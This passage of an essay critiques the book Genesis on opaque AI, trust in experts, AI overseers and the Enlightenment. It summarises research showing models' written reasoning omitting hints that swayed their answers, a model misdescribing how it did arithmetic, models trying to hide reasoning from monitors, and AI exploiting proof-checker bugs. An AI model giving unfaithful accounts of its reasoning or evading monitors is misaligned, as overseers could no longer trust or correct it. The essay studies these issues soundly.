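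Mundie partly concedes the point. When Coldiron mentioned the book's suggestion that universities may become places where people try to understand what AI has produced, Mundie agreed and brought up the Go players who study AlphaGo Zero. Such universities would have little to do if humans could not understand the insights.

### Results people can neither check nor understand

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), the philosopher Eamon Duede argues that opacity does little harm when researchers use a network to decide where to look and then justify what they find by other means. In one of his examples, from knot theory, a network found a relation between two kinds of measurement, and mathematicians used it to form a conjecture that they proved themselves. Halicin also fits his account well. But his argument holds only when there are other means of justification, and for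 many decisions there are none.

Tax policy is a good example. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2020) built a small simulated economy whose inhabitants gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for money. The inhabitants learned to earn more, while a separate program learned to set their income taxes. Its tax schedule beat one from a well-known economic formula by 16% on a measure that combined equality and productivity.

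That is a proper test, but only of the simulated economy. Suppose a finance ministry adopted a tax schedule from a much larger system of this kind. Nobody could say why the system had set one rate at 40% instead of 30%. Five years later the country might be richer, but the ministry wouldn't know how rich the country would have been under the old rates.

In the 1960s, Kissinger called this difficulty in foreign policy the problem of conjecture. A leader who acts early to prevent a disaster can never prove that the action was necessary. If the leader was following an opaque AI system, they also can't explain why they thought it was.

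If a system gives a 30% chance to each of 100 unrelated events and about 30 of them happen, that track record gives people grounds to trust its next forecast without knowing how it works. But chance alone typically shifts the count by about √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or 4.6 events, so 100 forecasts are barely enough to tell a true rate of 30% from one of 35%. Wars between great powers are too rare to provide a record even that long.

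Other decisions prevent the events that would show whether they were right. In his review for Issues in Science and Technology, Rotenberg lists decisions that people might have to accept from an AI without explanation: being refused credit, losing a job interview, or being told that research is not worth pursuing. An applicant who is refused a loan can't show that they would have repaid it, so the bank doesn't learn of its mistake. The bank could find out by lending to a random sample of the people its system rejects, but that costs money, and people often can't check decisions like these because nobody has paid for such a test.

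The fear in *Genesis* is most convincing for decisions of this sort. It's a little odd that the best-known examples, AlphaZero and halicin, come from chess and the laboratory, where results are easy to check.

### Why trust a human expert?

People already accept a great deal that they cannot check. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argues that a layperson may have good reasons to think an expert has good reasons for a claim, without knowing what the expert's reasons are. He concludes that relying on the expert is rational, often more so than insisting on thinking for oneself.

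Hardwig thinks scientists are in the same position. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone, so they had to trust one another. If he is right, the picture of science behind *Genesis* is too individualistic, because most people who believe a scientific result have never seen the steps behind it.

Kissinger and his coauthors could reasonably reply that when a layperson depends on an expert, other experts can question that expert, ask for the data and find the weak step. The layperson's trust ultimately rests on people who have seen the evidence, and experts who cheat can lose their careers. With an opaque system, that trust may rest on a machine whose makers can't explain the answer either.

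The reply doesn't require anyone to understand the expert's brain. In the 3 Takeaways podcast interview *AI Will Transform the World*, Mundie points out that people do not really know how their own brains work, while developers can at least observe their machines in operation and control the training. That's true, but when scientists question a colleague, they examine the colleague's argument.

Models can produce arguments too. Today's models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone can ask follow-up questions, as Kerr does. If the explanation leads Kerr to a valid proof, it doesn't matter whether the model found the theorem that way. But a rejected borrower wants to know what drove the decision, so the explanation has to describe accurately how the model reached it.

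Experiments suggest that a model's written reasoning is often not a faithful account of how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so brevity did not cause the omissions.

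*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a simpler mismatch. The researchers traced the activity inside a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

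People also give false accounts of their own choices. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes a study in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They strongly favored the rightmost pair, and almost all denied that its position had influenced them.

Readers can learn more from a model's written reasoning on hard problems, where the model may need that reasoning to reach an answer. A hint can sway a model without any written work, but the model may be unable to do a long calculation without writing down the intermediate steps. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, found that models had great trouble hiding their reasoning on such tasks unless they got substantial help. Newer models have since replaced those used in all of these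 experiments, so the percentages may have changed. Caution is still warranted because models can easily produce plausible explanations.

### Who vouches for the governor?

Mundie accepts that trust is an unsolved problem. He told 3 Takeaways that the usual talk of safety and alignment comes down to trust, and that little will turn out well without a "trust architecture". He means rules for how AI systems behave that society sets and imposes, instead of relying on each developer's best efforts. Countries would also need to agree on how to trust one another's systems, even while they compete.

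Mundie looks to what he calls *doxa*, a society's fundamental values, for the content of the rules. ISB's *From 'Genesis' to Reality*, an account of his public conversation at Town Hall Seattle, describes doxa as a possible mechanism for guiding AI behavior. The word is an awkward choice because in Plato's *Meno* doxa is opinion, and even a true opinion falls short of knowledge until someone can give the reason for it. *Genesis* warns about a very similar condition, in which people trust conclusions they cannot follow.

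AI systems would do much of the enforcing. Mundie argues that reconciling the rules of many societies involves a great many variables, and that AI handles such problems better than people do. He imagines special systems tuned to protect human civilization from actions other AIs might logically choose. He told Kaastrup-Larsen's listeners that he had spent the previous five or six years on how AIs could help govern all the others.

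But if people can't judge an ordinary AI system, it is hard to see how they could judge the AI that governs it. A third system could check the second, but the third would need checking too.

Lean shows how such a regress can stop. In 2026, AI models became good at finding bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's kernel, and some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug to pass off a false proof. According to Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, developers responded by writing many more checkers, reasoning that two independent programs are unlikely to share a mistake. Breitner built one with a formal proof of its correctness. Sutherland ran his checks on the Riemann proof with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had written the proof. That connection did no harm, because dozens of other people compiled the same code and got the same result.

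The method needs an exact standard of correctness and checkers that fail independently, and a governing AI is likely to lack both. No list of rules settles whether a tax schedule respects a society's values. Checkers are also less reliable as a group when they make the same mistakes. Suppose three AI overseers each miss 10% of bad decisions. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same bad decision only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If half of each overseer's misses come from a blind spot they all share, all three will miss at least 5% of bad decisions, which is at least fifty times as many.

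Models often share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Mundie's overseers would presumably be among the most accurate models available, and people would need them most for the decisions that nobody can check.

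## Whether AI reverses the Enlightenment

*Genesis* uses the term "dark enlightenment" for the prospect that people might obey machines they cannot check. The term is unrelated to the political movement called the Dark Enlightenment. In the passage that Ferguson quotes in his foreword, Kissinger and colleagues write that AI can make new and correct discoveries about the world by non-human methods. They say this unsettles both five hundred years of loyalty to the scientific method and the human claim to be alone in understanding reality. They then ask whether the age of AI might start a return to a "premodern acceptance of unexplained authority" instead of bringing progress.

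"Genesis" only asks whether AI will reverse the Enlightenment. Publishers Weekly reported the question as a caution, and some later writers have treated it as a description of what is already happening. The question combines three claims, any of which could be false on its own: that reason once replaced authority, that people defer to conclusions when they can't see the reasons for them, and that they will do so widely enough to change society.

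### Did reason replace authority?

Kissinger told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2021 that "reason dominated the perception" in the Enlightenment, but that people might interpret AI's unexplained results in a religious or mystical way. Scientists of the period did aim to rely on reason. The Royal Society, founded in London in 1660, took a motto that means roughly "take nobody's word for it".

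The Enlightenment changed people's habits less than its mottos suggest. The literary scholar John V. Fleming points out in *In Light of the Enlightenment* that interest in miraculous healing, magic and alchemy was widespread. Isaac Newton wrote a great deal about alchemy. *Dark-, Counter-, and Anti-Enlightenments*, a summary from the University of Melbourne, calls the Enlightenment "plural and contested". *Genesis* also oversimplifies the earlier period. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas set out objections to the doctrines he defended and answered them one at a time. Premodern authorities often had explanations, but ordinary people were not free to reject them.

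Immanuel Kant gave the classic definition of enlightenment in his December 1784 essay "What Is Enlightenment?". He defined it as a person's emergence from self-imposed immaturity, by which he meant the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. He blamed this immaturity on laziness and cowardice, not a lack of intelligence. People who can pay need not think, he wrote, because they can rely on a book for understanding, a pastor for conscience and a doctor for their diet. *Sapere Aude Artificial Intelligence and the Unfinished Project of the Enlightenment* applies this to AI, and its author worries that people will delegate judgment, not just the search for information.

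Enlightenment, on this definition, is something people do rather than a stage that Europe reached. Kant thought he lived in an age of enlightenment, but not in an enlightened age. He also accepted some obedience, and thought an officer should follow orders and a citizen should pay taxes, so long as both are free to criticize the orders and the taxes in public. A government that followed an AI's advice could meet this standard, but its citizens would find it hard to argue against a tax rate if nobody could tell them the reasons for it.

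The philosopher Yuk Hui replied to Kissinger's first essay on AI in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* (2019). He says Kissinger is wrong and the Enlightenment has not ended, because modern technology embodies its rationality and carries it on in another form. Hui also objects that Kissinger treats the Enlightenment as purely intellectual, when it was also a political movement that European navigation and weapons helped to spread through colonization. The same technology later let Japan and then China compete with the West. Hui connects Kissinger's pessimism with Oswald Spengler, the theorist of Western decline whom Kissinger had written about as a student, and wonders why an essay on the end of the Enlightenment closes by urging the United States to make AI a national priority.

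Hui is persuasive about the politics, since someone in a colony who met European science together with European soldiers had little reason to see it as the end of unexplained authority. His argument about continuity is weaker, because a machine can embody rationality while the people around it stop using their own, and Kant would have asked about the people. Hui also recalls Hegel's remark that Enlightenment faith replaced religious faith without its followers realizing that it was also a faith, which is harder for Kissinger to answer. Most people have always taken science on trust, so AI can reverse the Enlightenment only for those who were checking its claims themselves.

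### The Aztecs and the conquistadors

*Genesis* uses a historical story to show what happens when people do not check. According to Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025), one chapter opens with the Spanish landing in Mexico in 1519. The Aztecs seem to have taken the newcomers for gods. The Aztec emperor met the Spanish, took their advice and became their hostage before they took over. *Book review* reports that *Genesis* compares humanity's preparedness for AI to that of the Aztecs.

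The historian Camilla Townsend disputes that the Aztecs took the Spanish for gods. In "Burying the White Gods", a 2003 article in the American Historical Review, she argues that no good evidence for this survives from the time of the conquest. Cortés did not claim it in his letters. The story took shape decades later, in the work of Spanish writers who found it flattering and of young Indigenous men, educated by friars, who needed to explain how their elders had lost. On her account, Moctezuma had the coast watched and gathered intelligence about the strangers. The Spanish had steel, horses and ships, and they found allies among peoples who already hated the Aztecs.

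If Townsend is right, the analogy is about power, not credulity. Moctezuma could have understood quite well what he was facing and still lost. The allies are perhaps the closest parallel to the present, since a government may adopt an AI it doesn't fully trust to beat a rival. That danger is serious and belongs with the book's arguments about security, but it isn't evidence that people worship what they cannot explain.

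### Does AI weaken people's own reasoning?

Better evidence comes from a survey of 319 knowledge workers who already use AI, which Hao-Ping Lee, Advait Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft reported in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). The workers described 936 tasks for which they had used AI. Those who were more confident that the AI could do a task reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more. They also said their thinking had shifted from producing the work to checking it and fitting it together.

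The survey can't show whether trusting AI makes people think less, because people may trust AI with exactly those tasks that need little thought. The workers were also judging their own thinking. *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticizes surveys in the field generally for often relying on how people perceive their behavior rather than on how well they perform a task.

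Experiments avoid that problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports one in which researchers gave a group an AI assistant during a reading-comprehension test, then took it away for the last three problems. The 85 people in this group solved 76% of those problems, against 89% for the 83 people in the control group. Skipping doesn't account for the whole gap. The AI group skipped 8% of the problems, more than the control group did, but also got 16% wrong, against at most 11% for the control group. The researchers had already found the same pattern with mathematics problems.

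That effect is noticeable for a short exposure but modest, at about four-tenths of a problem out of three. The researchers measured it just after they removed the assistant, and some participants may simply have been annoyed to lose a tool halfway through. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have done worse the next day, let alone after ten years of using AI at work.

How people use an AI assistant probably matters as much as whether they have one. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, separates how often and when people ask for help from how much they still work out alone. *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (2026) similarly distinguishes chatbots that give finished answers from tutors designed to make students struggle productively. An earlier field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, with nearly a thousand high-school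 students in Turkey, supports this distinction. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later did 17% worse on an exam without it than students who had never had one. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help largely removed the harm.

These results support part of the fear in *Genesis*, but not the part about opacity. Anyone can check an answer about a short reading passage by rereading the passage. The participants in these studies stopped thinking about things they could have understood, which is the laziness Kant described. A fully transparent machine might have had the same effect on them.

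Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested the effects of transparency in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). They asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple model and showed some of them how it calculated its predictions. Those who could see the calculations were no better at following the model when it was right, and they were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much to look at. This counts against the idea that people defer to a model mainly because they can't see how it works, though it doesn't settle the matter, because a model with a handful of visible numbers is very different from a modern AI system.

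A more plausible version of the causal claim is that people stop checking a system's answers because relying on them is convenient, and then find it hard to start again because the system is opaque. Someone who has used a calculator for years can still relearn long division, but a ministry that has relied on an opaque system for that long may have no reasoning of its own to go back to.

### Priests, kings and a proof

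In *The New Human-Machine World*, Roger Berkowitz (2023), who directs the Hannah Arendt Center at Bard College, stated as fact what *Genesis* later posed as a question. He was writing about the Wall Street Journal essay that preceded the book. He wrote that in the age of AI, knowledge again becomes "humanly unknowable", but now belongs to an inhuman intelligence instead of God, and that people will be at the mercy of systems they cannot understand unless they merge their brains with their computers.

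Joseph de Weck's Guardian essay, "Our king, our priest, our feudal lord", opens with a drive in Marseille. A friend told de Weck to turn right, and the navigation app Waze told him to go straight. Hot and tired, he followed the app and got stuck at a construction site. De Weck also turns to Kant's definition of enlightenment. His example fits Kant's argument better than Kissinger's, because he could have understood the reasons for either route but followed the app to save himself trouble.

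The historian David A. Bell worries about nearly the opposite. In a passage reproduced in Delight Springs' *A.I. Is Shedding Enlightenment Values* (2025), he says that readers of a book follow its lead and put their own convictions at risk, whereas people who talk to an AI choose the questions and steer the conversation toward their own interests. An AI that discussed only what its users wanted to discuss would not have the kind of authority a priest has, but those users could still lose the habit of having their beliefs tested.

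The futurist Sinead Bovell borrowed Kissinger's title, "How the Enlightenment Ends", for a May 2026 essay. She applied *Genesis* to the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, which OpenAI had just announced. She wrote that science could now produce confirmed results whose reasoning is "structurally inaccessible", and that people might accept from a model what they once accepted from God. She was excited about AI in mathematics and science, but doubted that people could use it without "crowning" it.

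The disproof is a poor example of inaccessible reasoning, as the mathematics shows. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. As OpenAI (2026) explains, *n* points in a line give *n* − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2*n*. A rescaled grid does better, with *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs for some constant *C*. The term *C*/log log *n* shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could avoid this. The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where δ is above zero and stays the same as *n* grows. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

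The idea behind it can also be described. Erdős's grid comes from the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose extra symmetries produce more pairs at distance one. Number theorists knew these systems well but were surprised to find them relevant to points in a plane.

Bovell noted that OpenAI had not released the full 100-page document, but the company had published the proof on the day of the announcement, with an abridged version of the model's reasoning and a companion paper by outside mathematicians. That paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026), confirmed that the proof was valid. Thomas Bloom gave "a moderated yes" to his own question of whether it had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem. A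 public discussion of the best possible exponent began the day after the announcement (cited in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*, 2026), and a computer formalization of the disproof is dated 28 May (cited in *Automation Without Understanding*, 2026).

None of these mathematicians treated the model as an authority. One contributor to the companion paper did spend an evening wondering whether it would soon be "all over for mathematicians", but then asked what people could still do better. Bovell's worry fits November's unreadable Riemann proof much better, though people could test even that result.

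Mundie, Kissinger and Schmidt seem unsure whether everyone else would be as hard to impress. In one of the six futures that Ferguson lists from *Genesis*, AI reaches its greatest importance in religious structures instead of states. Schmidt told NPR that people might turn the new intelligence into a religion or fight a war against it. In the same interview, he imagined a perfect computer that told people what to do and predicted that "the people would revolt". Some groups could easily worship AI while others revolted against it. Mundie, quoting polls from memory, told Kaastrup-Larsen's listeners that only about 30% of Americans view AI favorably, against more than 80% of people in China. But people can still depend on technology they dislike, as many drivers do when they follow a navigation app that annoys them.

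### What the authors want people to do

Losey quotes the book's conclusion that people must "retain and exercise the power of conscious choice". Mundie, Kissinger and Schmidt worry that many will become passive consumers of what AI produces, but they trust human instinct to correct this in time, so that people keep working for "pleasure and pride" even when they don't need the pay. The reading experiment gives some reason to doubt that instinct, since people who had just had help gave up sooner.

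*Genesis* also makes a large exception to conscious choice. It suggests that in security, people may accept a machine's impartiality as superior to human self-interest, much as a divorcing couple accepts a mediator. But a couple can ask their mediator for reasons and leave if the reasons are bad. If people couldn't do the same with an AI that kept the peace between states, they would be accepting unexplained authority in the field where mistakes do the most harm.

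Genesis offers a definition of dignity as a guide to where to stop. It suggests that AI probably has no dignity, because AIs are not born and do not die, feel neither insecurity nor fear, and have no inclinations that would make good or evil their own. Dignity therefore seems to belong to vulnerable beings who could do wrong and can choose not to. In his 2026 interview, Mundie instead says that dignity needs rethinking because people have always attached so much of it to their work, and AI will redefine work. That is a problem of employment, which a society could solve without deciding whether machines have dignity.

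Mundie, Kissinger and Schmidt would rather make machines more like humans than humans more like machines, partly because they worry that a biological upgrade might backfire and leave people more limited than before. But according to The Washington Times (2024), they say that training AI to understand humans and then hoping it will respect them is not a sufficient strategy, and they admit that it is hard to decide whose values the machines should follow.

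Mundie sounds much less cautious on his own. He told Kaastrup-Larsen's audience that human evolution as it has always been is over, and that he expects humans to design a successor to *Homo sapiens*. He sees three possible outcomes for human and machine intelligence: one may so far exceed the other that their relationship becomes irrelevant or worse, the two may live in lasting symbiosis, or they may merge into a hybrid. He says that people already repair hearing and sight with devices, and that a hundred years' worth of further change might take only ten.

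This doesn't strictly contradict the book, which warns against *premature* coevolution and calls extreme redesign only "generally" undesirable. But coexistence is supposed to give people time to decide what they want to become, and ten years is not much time for that. Also, if dignity depends on being born, dying and feeling fear, then every step that frees people from these things makes it less clear that their successors would have dignity.

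Merging is also the only escape Berkowitz allowed in 2023. A hybrid might be able to follow the machine's reasoning, and so would not have to accept it on authority. People who chose not to merge would then have to trust the hybrid's account of it.
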